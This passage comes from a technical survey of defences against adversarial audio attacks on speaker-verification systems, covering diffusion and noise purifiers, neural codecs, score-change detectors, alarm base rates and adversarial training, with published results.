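The model generates new speech by starting from pure noise and running every reverse step. To purify a recording, it adds a little noise, up to a chosen step $t^*$, and runs the reverse steps from there. The theoretical argument, which comes from work on images, is that adding noise makes attacked and clean recordings statistically more alike. Once they are similar enough, a network that turns noisy speech into clean speech should work on both. But too much noise erases the vocal characteristics that identify the speaker, so $t^*$ has to be small.

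AudioPure brought this method from images to audio in 2023, using a diffusion model trained only on genuine recordings. Later that year Bai and colleagues introduced diffusion-based adversarial purification (DAP), the first diffusion purifier for speaker verification, and trained it on recordings attacked with PGD. They tested it on 1,000 trials with 50-step attacks. The entries are EERs in percent:

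| Defence | Genuine speech | PGD | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 91.68 | 92.13 |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.48 |
| DAP, 1,000 training iterations | 2.51 | 3.34 | 2.32 |
| DAP, 80,000 training iterations | 1.25 | 7.09 | 2.07 |

Longer training halved the errors on genuine speech but doubled those under PGD, which fits the trade-off between copying the voice and copying the perturbation. Plain noise gave results close to DAP's in this table. In further tests on ECAPA-TDNN, DAP did slightly better than noise against PGD with 50 or more steps and slightly worse against iterated FGSM.

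DAP's clearest advantage was in how the speech sounded. On PESQ, a standard computed speech-quality score with a maximum of about 4.5, attacked recordings scored 3.12 after DAP and 1.56 after added noise. Five listeners compared 50 purified recordings with the originals and heard no difference in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%.

### How much the noise contributes

If noise alone does nearly as well as noise followed by a diffusion model, the reverse process may be unnecessary. Bai and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by running AudioPure with and without its reverse steps. They attacked ECAPA-TDNN with 50 steps of MI-FGSM, which raises its EER to 69.35% when there is no defence:

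| Forward steps | Full process: genuine EER | Full process: attacked EER | Noise only: genuine EER | Noise only: attacked EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 3.85% | 2.80% | 4.05% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.70% | 4.15% | 4.90% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 7.00% | 5.70% | 5.95% |

One forward step alone leaves an attacked EER of 4.05%, compared with 3.85% for the full process. The difference is four of the 2,000 impostor trials and four of the 2,000 owner trials, small enough to be chance. The full process also took eleven times as long. As a control, the researchers applied the forward formula without the noise, which only lowered the volume slightly, and the EER stayed at 69.35%.

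The formula shows why this resembles the plain noise defence. In the schedule that the paper gives for its own method, $\beta_1$ is 0.0001, so the first step is

$$x_1 = 0.99995\,x + 0.01\,\epsilon$$

This is the old defence with noise at σ = 0.01 and an imperceptible change in volume. AudioPure's first step gives almost the same results as noise at σ = 0.01, so it seems to add about the same amount of noise.

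The comparison shows that AudioPure's denoiser contributes little, but other denoisers might contribute more. The paper also reports the signal-to-distortion ratio, which compares the power of the original speech with the power of everything in the output that differs from it. The ratio was 12.49 dB after the full AudioPure process and 12.42 dB after adding noise alone, so AudioPure's single reverse step removed almost none of the noise.

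The same paper later adds a more effective denoiser after the new noise predictor. This raised the ratio from 13.09 dB to 21.14 dB, but it also restored some of the attack's effect, increasing the attacked EER from 4.45% to 5.45%.

### Learning which noise to add

If the protection comes from the noise, a better noise might protect as well and harm honest users less. This is the idea behind the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP) of Bai and colleagues. "Positive-incentive noise" is an existing term for noise that makes a task easier instead of harder. In its main version, PnP-Diff, a network computes a waveform $\tilde\varepsilon$ from the submitted recording and combines it with random noise:

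$$\varepsilon_\omega(x,t) = \lambda\,\frac{\tilde\varepsilon(x,t)}{\|\tilde\varepsilon(x,t)\|_2} + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;\epsilon$$

The mixture then takes the place of the Gaussian noise in the forward step:

$$\hat x = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\omega(x,t)$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, the learned and random parts have nearly equal weights. (Read literally, the first formula gives the learned part a total energy of about a half, spread over tens of thousands of samples, which would make it negligible beside the random part. The actual program presumably scales it up.)

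The network trains with the help of a frozen verifier, meaning one whose parameters do not change. Each training example is a genuine recording $x$ and an attacked version of it, $x^{\text{adv}}$. PnP adds its noise to both, and the verifier scores each result against the clean original. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \phi\big(s(x,\hat x)\big) + \phi\big(s(x,\hat x^{\text{adv}})\big) + \gamma\left(\|\varepsilon_\omega(x)\|_2^2 + \|\varepsilon_\omega(x^{\text{adv}})\|_2^2\right)$$

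$$\phi(s) = \max(0,\;0.9 - s)$$

The first term penalises noise that makes an honest user sound like somebody else to the verifier. The second penalises noise that fails to bring an attacked recording back to its true speaker. Neither applies once the score reaches 0.9. The last term, with a small weight $\gamma$, keeps the noise quiet. The gradient passes through the verifier to the noise, much as in a white-box attack, but here it helps preserve the speaker's identity.

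At login, the network runs only once, the system mixes its output into the recording, and the verifier scores the mixture. The whole process has a real-time factor of 0.014.

### Neural codecs and a common test

The most recent candidates are neural codecs. Like MP3, they compress audio for storage or transmission, but they use a trained encoder and decoder instead of hand-designed rules. The encoder turns short stretches of sound into entries from a learned codebook, and the decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. Choosing the nearest entry is a form of rounding, so, like quantisation, it can discard a small perturbation.

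Bai and colleagues compared three codecs with the other purifiers on the same 4,000 trials. The attackers did not know about any of the defences. In the table below, the attacked EER is the average over nine conditions: MI-FGSM and two forms of PGD, each with 10, 50 and 200 steps.

| Purifier | Trained on adversarial examples? | Genuine EER | Attacked EER | FAKEBOB success | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
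| None | – | 1.25% | 60.82% | 76.60% | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.005 | No training | 2.20% | 3.61% | 4.07% | 0.006 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | No training | 2.95% | 3.49% | 3.13% | 0.006 |
| Noise, σ = 0.02 | No training | 4.35% | 5.03% | 2.53% | 0.006 |
| DAP | Yes | 1.65% | 16.62% | 6.40% | 0.072 |
| AudioPure | No | 2.90% | 3.49% | 2.87% | 0.050 |
| AudioPure, steps chosen per recording | No | 2.95% | 3.72% | 3.20% | 1.085 |
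| SpeechTokenizer codec | No | 2.50% | 7.36% | 5.67% | 0.018 |
| DAC codec | No | 1.70% | 12.79% | 3.33% | 0.017 |
| AcademiCodec codec | No | 5.35% | 7.83% | 2.40% | 0.017 |
| PnP-Gaussian | Yes | 4.30% | 5.69% | 3.07% | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | Yes | 1.75% | 3.28% | 3.40% | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | Yes | 2.40% | 3.37% | 2.40% | 0.014 |

The codecs illustrate the copying problem. DAC reproduces speech most faithfully and degrades verification of genuine speech least, but it lets through far more white-box attacks than the other two. AcademiCodec degrades verification of genuine speech most and is the best at stopping FAKEBOB. SpeechTokenizer lies between them on genuine speech. All three are far less effective than plain noise against white-box attacks.

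DAP did much worse in this comparison than in the 2023 paper. Its EER was 28.15% under 50 steps of MI-FGSM and 21.85% under 50 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD, whereas the earlier paper reported figures below 8%. Bai and colleagues retrained DAP on the same attacked recordings as PnP-Diff, so a lack of suitable training data does not explain the worse results.

The more likely explanation is that the two papers describe the method differently. The 2023 paper describes DAP as adding noise before the reverse process, while the 2026 paper describes it as applying the reverse process directly to the attacked recording. Without the added noise, which provides most of the protection, a purifier should preserve genuine speech very well but leave too much of the perturbation in place, as DAP does in the table.

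PnP-Diff has the lowest attacked EER, but it beats plain noise at 0.01 by only 0.2 points, and it did worse than noise under 50 steps of MI-FGSM (4.45% against 3.80%). However, it rejected fewer genuine users at the equal-error threshold, 35 of 2,000 compared with 59 for noise. Learning the noise therefore recovers about 70% of the accuracy lost on genuine speech with plain noise, but takes roughly twice the processing time.

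The noise schedule matters as much as the learning. PnP-Gaussian, which adds its learned noise directly to the recording without using the forward formula to set the level, did worse than ordinary noise at 0.01 on both kinds of speech. Choosing the number of AudioPure steps separately for each recording didn't help, and it took longer than the recording lasts.

PnP-Diff also had an advantage over noise, AudioPure and the codecs because it was trained on recordings attacked with 50 steps of PGD against ECAPA-TDNN, the verifier used in the test. However, it also worked against attacks on other verifiers. Under 50 steps of MI-FGSM, computed separately against each verifier, it reduced the EER from 65.20% to 2.90% on CAM++, from 69.95% to 0.70% on ResNet and from 57.45% to 0.70% on SimAMResNet. The paper gives no figures for plain noise on those three, so it is unclear how much of the improvement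 comes from training.

These figures are all for an attacker who does not compute the perturbation through the purifier. Against one who does, the EER with one-step PnP-Diff rises to 11.15%.

### Whether anything removes the perturbation

A low EER after purification shows that the verifier can recognise the speaker again, but not that the perturbation is gone. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the two separately. They counted a recording as restored if the original speech had at least 100,000 times (50 dB) the power of the difference between the original and the purified recording.

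The attacks on LibriSpeech recordings used MI-FGSM and, separately, a trained generator network that produces a perturbation in one pass. Both were meant to stop the system from recognising who was speaking.

The study varied how much the remover knew. An ignorant remover has no information about the perturbation and uses a general method such as noise, quantisation or a vocoder. A semi-informed remover can run the attack and trains on pairs of original and attacked recordings. A well-informed remover trains together with the generator, so that each adapts to the other. The table gives results for male speakers, whose original recordings had an EER of 1.21%:

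| Treatment | EER, MI-FGSM | Closeness to original | EER, generator | Closeness to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.74% | 31.23 dB | 18.62% | 32.43 dB |
| Added noise | 13.03% | 23.92 dB | 4.92% | 24.14 dB |
| Quantisation | 18.51% | 26.73 dB | 3.94% | 26.95 dB |
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 13.69% | – | 8.65% | – |
| Denoiser trained on ordinary noise | 56.63% | 31.29 dB | 18.07% | 32.38 dB |
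| Denoiser trained on the attack | 30.67% | 35.10 dB | 1.31% | 40.02 dB |
| Remover trained with the generator | – | – | 1.21% | 50.29 dB |

Added noise and quantisation made the speaker much easier to recognise, even though they moved the recording further from the original. They mask or distort the perturbation without removing it. The denoiser trained on MI-FGSM brought the audio closer to the original than any other treatment, but the EER was still more than twice as high as with added noise. Evidently, a perturbation can lose a good part of its energy and still work, but covering it with louder, random noise disrupts it.

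An ordinary denoiser had no effect, although it belongs to a family of models that had ranked among the best in a public noise-removal contest. Chen and colleagues had trained it on recordings with background noise, which adversarial perturbations apparently don't resemble closely enough for the denoiser to remove them.

The generator's perturbations were much easier to remove. Chen and colleagues suggest that a perturbation from a one-pass network is simpler to learn than one from an iterative attack. The network applies the same fixed function to every recording, and another network can learn to reverse it, while MI-FGSM solves a new problem for each recording. Full restoration was possible only when the generator and remover had trained together, which a real attacker would not agree to. A bank defending against MI-FGSM is in the position of the ignorant or semi-informed remover.

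The general methods were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. On recordings of male Mandarin speakers, the generator's perturbations raised the EER from 1.22% to 34.25%. Added noise lowered it only to 26.33%, while the jointly trained remover lowered it to 1.67%.

### Perturbations that protect privacy

Tools such as V-Cloak and VoiceCloak add adversarial perturbations to a recording so that someone can publish it without letting others identify the voice automatically. People can still follow the speech, but a verifier no longer links it to the speaker's other recordings. Hiding a speaker's identity in this way is of little use to an impostor.

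Here, the person who adds the perturbation is protecting themselves, and whoever runs the verifier is the intruder. The purifier works the same way in either case, because nothing in the audio marks a perturbation as hostile or protective. In the LibriSpeech tests, MI-FGSM raised the EER to 56.74%, so the verifier did worse than chance. Adding noise brought its accuracy to 87% at the equal-error threshold. The intruder needed no training data and no knowledge of the tool that made the perturbation.

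The person seeking privacy is also at a disadvantage because they can't change the perturbation in copies of a recording that others have stored. A bank can replace its purifier when a new attack appears, but anyone with a copy of the published recording can try every later purifier on it.

The jointly trained remover could be useful as a key. The owner could publish the altered speech and give the remover only to people who should be able to recover the original. But this protection would be weak if the generator were publicly available, because anyone could use it to produce pairs of original and altered recordings and train their own remover. In the semi-informed tests, such a remover brought the EER for male speakers down to 1.31%, almost as low as on the untouched recordings.

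## Detecting adversarial recordings

A detector affects honest users only when it flags a genuine recording (a false alarm), whereas a purifier alters every recording.

The two main kinds of detector are trained classifiers and score-change detectors. A classifier must be trained on examples of attacked audio to recognize it. A score-change detector scores a recording, processes it, scores it again, and rejects it if the score has changed too much. This method doesn't require attacked recordings for training.

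### Training a classifier on attacked speech

In *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to distinguish adversarial recordings from genuine ones. For each kind of attack, they made about 4,500 adversarial versions of VoxCeleb1 recordings by altering the acoustic features instead of the waveform. They trained the network on 30 speakers and tested it on 10 others.

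When the test attack matched the training attack, the classifier labelled more than 99% of recordings correctly. The researchers then switched attacks. Iterated FGSM changes all the feature values a little, whereas the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes one value at a time, always the one with the most effect on the score. The table gives the detection EER, the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of attacks as it flags of genuine recordings:

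| Training attack | Tested on iterated FGSM | Tested on JSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 0.18% | 50.55% |
| JSMA | 10.15% | 0.46% |
| Both | 0.46% | 0.92% |

A classifier trained only on iterated FGSM did no better than chance against JSMA. One trained only on JSMA had a 10.15% error rate against iterated FGSM, but achieving that rate requires choosing the threshold after seeing the new attack. At its original threshold, the classifier correctly labeled only 57.73% of a test set that was about half adversarial. If it still accepted nearly all the genuine recordings, it caught fewer than one in five attacks.

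Training on both attacks solved the problem for those two. Li and colleagues suggest adding as many known attacks as possible, but that still leaves the defender exposed to unpublished attacks.

A defender should train the classifier on faint attacks, because detection generalised from faint perturbations to large ones but not the reverse. A classifier trained on the faintest iterated FGSM perturbations recognised ones more than six times larger with 99.83% accuracy. One trained on the largest perturbations was 48.61% accurate on the faintest, about what it would get by calling every recording genuine.

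Changing the verifier under attack did less harm. When the classifier was trained on attacks against an i-vector system and tested on attacks against an r-vector system, its accuracy fell to 72.45%, but its detection EER was only 6.27%. It still ranked most attacked recordings above genuine ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender who has never seen the new attack cannot know where to move the threshold.

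### Scoring the recording twice

A score-change detector applies some operation $T$ to the recording $x$ and compares the verifier's scores before and after:

$$d(x) = |s(x) - s(T(x))|, \qquad \text{refuse if } d(x) > \tau_{\text{det}}$$

$T$ should leave the speaker recognisable but disrupt a perturbation. Genuine speech then keeps roughly the same score, while an attacked recording loses much of the score that the perturbation added.

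Suppose the verifier accepts scores of 0.40 or more and the detector rejects any recording whose score changes by more than 0.10. An owner's recording scores 0.70 before $T$ and 0.67 after it, a change of 0.03. An impostor's adversarial recording scores 0.75 before and 0.50 after. $T$ would fail as a purifier here, because 0.50 is still enough to get in, but the detector rejects the recording because its score changed by 0.25.

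To set $\tau_{\text{det}}$, the defender runs $T$ on many genuine recordings and picks the value that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, exceed. This requires no knowledge of any attack. Because the detector uses the absolute value of the score change, it can also catch a recording altered to lock the owner out, whose score should rise after $T$.

Detection adds a second pass through the verifier and the time to compute $T$. The designs below differ almost entirely in their choice of $T$.

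### Masking parts of the spectrogram

A verifier can recognise a speaker from part of the spectrogram, but an adversarial perturbation is usually spread over all of it. Masking the parts that carry little of the voice should therefore weaken the attack more than it impairs recognition of the speaker. Early masks followed fixed rules, such as erasing the highest frequencies or erasing each cell whose strength is close to that of its neighbour in the next frequency band.

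Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *LMD*, replaced the rules with a learnable mask detector (LMD). A network reads the spectrogram and gives each cell a number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the cells by these numbers, collected in the mask $M$, and converts the result back to audio for the second score, $\hat s$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|M\|_1 + \lambda_s \max(0,\;|s-\hat s| - 0.05) + \lambda_b\,\|M\odot(1-M)\|_2^2$$

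The first term rewards the network for erasing as much as possible. The second penalises it whenever a genuine recording's score moves by more than 0.05. The last pushes every number in the mask towards 0 or 1, so that the network either keeps a cell or erases it. Setting $\lambda_b$ to 0 removes this last term and gives a soft mask, which can turn a cell down without erasing it. The network trains only on genuine speech.

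The main tests attacked ECAPA-TDNN with iterated FGSM, in versions from 5 steps with a limit of 5 units per sample to 200 steps with a limit of 200. The researchers added white noise to the genuine recordings at the same level as the perturbations, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing noise. The table gives the share of attacks detected, with the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder as an alternative $T$ in the last row:

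| Operation $T$ | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Erase high frequencies | 73.30% | 52.28% |
| Erase cells similar to their neighbours | 78.97% | 66.15% |
| LMD, soft mask | 90.72% | 82.35% |
| LMD, nearly all-or-nothing mask | 91.07% | 88.37% |
| Vocoder | 93.15% | 88.80% |

Learning the mask greatly improved detection, especially when false alarms had to be rare, but the older vocoder method still detected slightly more attacks at both settings. Chen and colleagues found that LMD did better on individual attacks. At 50 steps, its all-or-nothing mask had a detection EER of 0.8%, compared with 1.3% for the vocoder.

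### Vocoders and codecs

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use a neural vocoder to detect adversarial recordings. Its detector resynthesises the recording with Parallel WaveGAN and then scores it again. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the vocoder with 15 versions of six neural codecs.

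Both studies attacked an x-vector verifier with iterated FGSM and used test trials from VoxCeleb1. Griffin-Lim, an older method that rebuilds a waveform without any training, served as a baseline. The detection rates are for 1% false alarms, and the last two columns show the verifier's EER when $T$ acts as a purifier:

| Operation $T$ | Detected, limit of 5 units | Limit of 10 | Limit of 15 | Genuine EER after $T$ | Attacked EER after $T$, limit of 10 |
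|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.88% | 90.57% |
| Griffin-Lim | 56.07% | 75.04% | 82.27% | 3.81% | 49.76% |
| Vocoder | 81.60% | 94.76% | 97.56% | 3.39% | 52.20% |
| FunCodec | 86.31% | 96.32% | 98.30% | 3.45% | 50.97% |
| DAC | 90.97% | 97.90% | 99.32% | 3.32% | 29.31% |

Purifying these attacks with the vocoder leaves the verifier no better than chance, but the vocoder can detect about 95% of them. Griffin-Lim purifies slightly better but is far worse at detection. It disturbs the perturbation as much as the vocoder does, but it disturbs genuine speech more, so the defender must set a higher threshold.

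This also explains why DAC is the best detector in this comparison, even though it let through far more white-box attacks than plain noise did in the purification tests. It reproduces genuine speech so closely that the score hardly changes, so even a moderate change stands out. At the other extreme, the EnCodec version in the study compressed speech to 1.5 kbit/s and detected only 31.83% of attacks at the limit of 10 units, because the score changes for genuine and attacked recordings overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

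Detection also depends on how well $T$ matches the speech. The vocoder in the table was trained on VoxCeleb1, the same collection as the test recordings, though with different speakers. Another version, trained on a collection in six languages, detected 88.77% of attacks at the limit of 10 units, missing more than twice as many as the first. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe their detector as independent of the dataset.

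### Attacks that barely move the score

All these detectors miss attacks whose score stays nearly the same after $T$. This can happen when the perturbation is faint, because it didn't raise the score much. LMD's all-or-nothing mask had a detection EER of 16.10% against five-step attacks, twenty times its EER against 50-step attacks.

A strong perturbation can have the same effect if $T$ fails to remove it. When Wu and colleagues used a Gaussian filter as $T$ and allowed 5% false alarms, they detected 68.57% of attacks at a perturbation limit of 5 units but only 34.54% at 20. The larger perturbations presumably passed through the filter, so both scores were high and close together. The results for LMD's soft mask are more direct evidence. With 200 attack steps, the verifier's EER was 97.60% after the soft mask, compared with 30.00% after the all-or-nothing mask. The detection EER was also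 more than five times as high with the soft mask as with the all-or-nothing one.

Transferred attacks were the hardest to detect. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on one verifier and submitted them to another, and the detection EER was between 36% and 57% for every detector they tried. Most of these attacks failed to fool the second verifier, and the highest success rate was 23%. A detector that looks for score changes can't detect a perturbation that leaves the score unchanged, but missing such a perturbation does the defender no harm.

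But the detectors also performed poorly on the transferred recordings that succeeded, with a detection EER of about 20% at best. Those recordings had only just crossed the acceptance threshold, so $T$ did not lower their scores by much. Purification may work better against such attacks, because a small drop in the score is enough to reject them.

None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. A later chapter covers attackers who know about it, and another covers attacks played through a loudspeaker, for which *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* provides a dataset and a detector.

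### Using the words to rebuild the voice

The Mask Diffusion Detector (MDD; Bai, Chen and colleagues, August 2025) combines masking with a diffusion model. Whisper transcribes each recording, and the diffusion model uses the transcript as a guide to which sounds to restore.

The forward process differs from the one in an ordinary diffusion model. Instead of fading the spectrogram $x$ into pure noise, it fades it into a partly blanked copy $x_m$ with weak noise on top:

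$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_m + 0.1\,\epsilon)$$

The reverse process therefore has to fill in the blanked squares as well as remove the noise. A vocoder turns the rebuilt spectrogram into audio, and the verifier scores the result. The model trains only on genuine speech from LibriSpeech.

The researchers tested MDD on 1,000 recordings they attacked with 50 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD against ECAPA-TDNN. With a tenth of the spectrogram masked, MDD detected 98.0% of them at a 10% false alarm rate and 96.9% at 5%. Without masking, it detected 96.2% and 95.0%, so masking added about two percentage points. Masking half the spectrogram reduced detection to 76.3% at a 5% false alarm rate.

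Even with the whole spectrogram blanked, MDD detected 47.6% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, although the rebuilt speech could no longer be used to identify speakers (its EER was 49.4%). The second score then presumably carries no information, and the detector flags recordings only because their first score is unusually high. It can therefore catch attacks that push an impostor's score above a typical owner's.

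The paper reports that MDD detects far more attacks than codecs do, with DAC detecting only 65.8% at 5% false alarms. However, the researchers had retrained the codecs on MDD's small training set, and the retrained DAC raised the EER on genuine speech from 1.4% to 33.0%. A codec that loses this much of the speaker's identity cannot work as $T$. In the 2024 tests, the publicly released DAC detected about 99% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, though with a different verifier and a different attack.

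MDD also depends on an accurate transcript. It is reasonable to expect one when an attack changes only the apparent speaker, but a perturbation that also altered the words could make the transcript wrong. A later chapter discusses detectors built for both speaker verification and speech recognition.

### Purifiers as detectors

Any purifier can serve as $T$. In July 2026, Bai and colleagues tested theirs in this role, including PnP-Diff, which adds partly learned noise. They set the thresholds on clean trials to allow 1% false alarms and attacked ECAPA-TDNN with 50 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD:

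| Operation $T$ | Attacks detected | Attacked EER after purification |
|---|---|---|
| PnP-Diff, one step | 96.60% | 3.55% |
| PnP-Diff followed by AudioPure | 96.60% | 3.90% |
| SpeechTokenizer codec | 95.95% | 8.65% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 95.60% | 3.40% |
| AudioPure | 94.75% | 3.55% |
| PnP-Diff followed by its own denoiser | 94.70% | 4.80% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 94.55% | 3.35% |
| MDD | 94.10% | 18.00% |
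| PnP-Gaussian | 93.40% | 6.15% |

The rates span barely three points. PnP-Diff did best, helped by having been trained on the exact attack used in this test. SpeechTokenizer came within 0.65 points without that training. Plain noise, which takes the least computation, was about two points behind.

The MDD entry is less certain than the others. Bai and colleagues credit it to the 2025 paper, but that paper gives detection rates only at false alarm rates of 5% and 10%. The two papers share several authors, so the 94.10% may come from an unpublished result.

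A system that already purifies recordings can also detect adversarial ones with little extra computation. It has to score the original recording as well as the purified one. With ECAPA-TDNN, this should add about 0.006 to PnP-Diff's real-time factor of 0.014, bringing the total to about 0.2 seconds for ten seconds of speech.

False alarms are a bigger problem. At its equal-error threshold, ECAPA-TDNN already rejects 1.25% of owners. If a detector refuses another 1%, the total could reach 2.25%, compared with 1.75% when PnP-Diff only purifies. The total could be even higher because the researchers set the detection threshold on all clean trials, half of which pair a recording with somebody else's enrolment, and $T$ may well change the high scores of owners more than the low scores of strangers.

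### How many alarms are real

Detection rates above 95% sound decisive, but how far to believe an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $p$ of logins are attacks, and the detector flags a share $D$ of attacks and a share $F$ of genuine recordings, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

PnP-Diff detects 96.6% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, a million logins include 100 attacks, and the detector flags about 97 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate logins, or 9,999. Just under 1% of its roughly 10,096 alarms are therefore real attacks.

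The share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Plain noise would flag two fewer attacks per million logins, which would lower that share only from 0.96% to 0.94%. In its 2024 test, DAC detected about 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At those rates, about 9% of alarms would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be around 0.01%, a tenth of the lowest rate these studies tested. Measuring a rate that low would also take much larger tests. In the VoxCeleb1 list of 37,720 trials, which Wu and colleagues used, only about four genuine trials would fall beyond such a threshold, too few to set it reliably. A threshold set on one collection of recordings also may not give the same false-alarm rate for customers with other microphones and noisier rooms. Bai and colleagues cite this need for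 calibration as a reason to prefer purification.

The figure of one attack in 10,000 is only an assumption. If a service were under active attack and one login in 100 were adversarial, about half of the logins that the same PnP-Diff detector flagged would be actual attacks.

### What to do after an alarm

The detection papers barely discuss what to do after an alarm. Wu and colleagues describe the purpose of detection as spotting adversarial recordings and "filtering them away", which would be reasonable if most alarms were real. When 99 in 100 are false, the response has to be tolerable to an honest customer. Locking every flagged account would shut out about 10,000 customers to stop 97 attacks.

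Asking for a passcode or a confirmation on a registered phone is a better first response than refusal. It takes an honest customer a few seconds, and it stops an attacker who has only the audio. The service can then tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate, because a false alarm no longer leads directly to a refusal.

Asking the customer to speak again is easier but weaker. Whatever caused a false alarm the first time, such as a poor microphone, may well cause another. Two in a row would therefore probably affect more than the one honest customer in 10,000 expected if false alarms occurred at random. The attacker also gets another attempt, so the service has to limit repeats, as it does with added noise.

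Repeated alarms on one account are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. At PnP-Diff's rates, an attack is 96.6 times as likely as a genuine login to trigger an alarm, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 96.6. If the odds start at one in 10,000, the same person makes all the attempts, and the alarms are independent, the probability of an attack is about 1% after one alarm, 48% after two and 99% after three. A service could ask for a passcode after the first alarm, then freeze voice login and start a human review after the third.

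The independence assumption is weakest for customers whose ordinary speech often triggers the detector, so the service should compare each customer's alarm count with that customer's history. It should also count alarms on recordings that the verifier rejects anyway. These recordings need no extra check at the time, but they may come from an attacker who is still trying to make one that gets through.

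## Training and certifying a more robust verifier

Purifiers and detectors leave the verifier itself vulnerable to small perturbations. The alternative is to make the verifier harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by attacking the network throughout its training, but it cannot guarantee that a stronger attack will fail later. Certification proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change a decision, but it takes a lot of computing time.

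### Training on the worst perturbation

Most verification networks learn by classifying speakers. During training, a final layer assigns a probability to each training speaker, and the loss $L$ is high when the true speaker $y$ gets a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss. The developers then discard the final layer and keep the embedding.

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each recording with the loss on the worst version of it that an attacker could make within the limit $\varepsilon$:

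$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

In this min-max problem, the attacker chooses a perturbation to maximise the loss, and the defender trains the network to minimise that loss. Finding the most damaging perturbation exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the training program runs an attack such as PGD and uses the most damaging perturbation it finds. Training with a weak attack therefore leaves the verifier poorly defended.

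Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, used this training step:

1. Take a batch of recordings whose speakers are known.
2. Attack the network as it currently stands with ten steps of PGD to produce adversarial recordings, and label each with its true speaker.
3. Compute the loss on equal numbers of clean and adversarial recordings and average the two.
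4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that average.

After each weight update, the next batch needs new perturbations because the old ones may no longer work. Each attack step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. Jati and colleagues used no more than ten steps because more would have required too much computation. With ten steps, training on an adversarial recording takes about eleven passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

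Adding random noise to the training speech takes much less computation, but it did not help. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD stayed at zero with Gaussian noise on the same scale as the perturbation limit. Random noise of that size almost never pushes the network in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Results from 2020

Jati and colleagues trained a small network (219,000 parameters) to identify 251 LibriSpeech speakers. The attacker could change each sample by up to 0.002 of full scale (about 66 units) and succeeded if the network named any wrong speaker. *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) kept the same speakers, network design and perturbation limit but changed how the attack used in training chose its perturbations.

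An attack that only raises the classification loss can produce perturbations that are too much alike. The network may even learn to read the speaker's name from the perturbation instead of the voice, a problem known as label leaking. Hybrid adversarial training (HAT) searches for perturbations that raise three quantities at once:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{FS}} + L_{\text{M}}$$

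$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The feature-scattering loss $L_{\text{FS}}$ measures how much the network's outputs for a whole batch of perturbed recordings differ from its outputs for the originals, without using speaker labels. The margin loss $L_{\text{M}}$ grows as the highest score for a wrong speaker rises relative to the correct speaker's score. HAT uses the sum of the three losses only to find perturbations, then updates the weights using $L_{\text{CE}}$ on clean and perturbed recordings.

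The table gives the percentage of recordings for which each network identified the speaker correctly. The PGD attacks used 100 steps in Jati and colleagues' study and 40 in Pal and colleagues'. The Carlini–Wagner attack directly optimizes the gap between the true speaker's score and the highest score among the other speakers.

| Study | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_\infty$ |
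|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati | Ordinary | 94 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Jati | One-step FGSM | 82 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Jati | Smoothness penalty | 96 | 44 | 0 | 10 |
| Jati | Ten-step PGD | 92 | 73 | 43 | 58 |
| Pal | Ordinary | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Pal | One-step FGSM | 97.64 | 57.04 | 9.59 | 12.37 |
| Pal | Feature scattering alone | 96.12 | 82.85 | 53.19 | 32.54 |
| Pal | Ten-step PGD | 97.30 | 88.78 | 75.55 | 75.34 |
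| Pal | HAT | 97.68 | 90.06 | 78.84 | 78.52 |

Training on a one-step attack gave little protection against multi-step attacks. The smoothness penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the network's output after small changes in its input, improved clean accuracy but failed completely against PGD.

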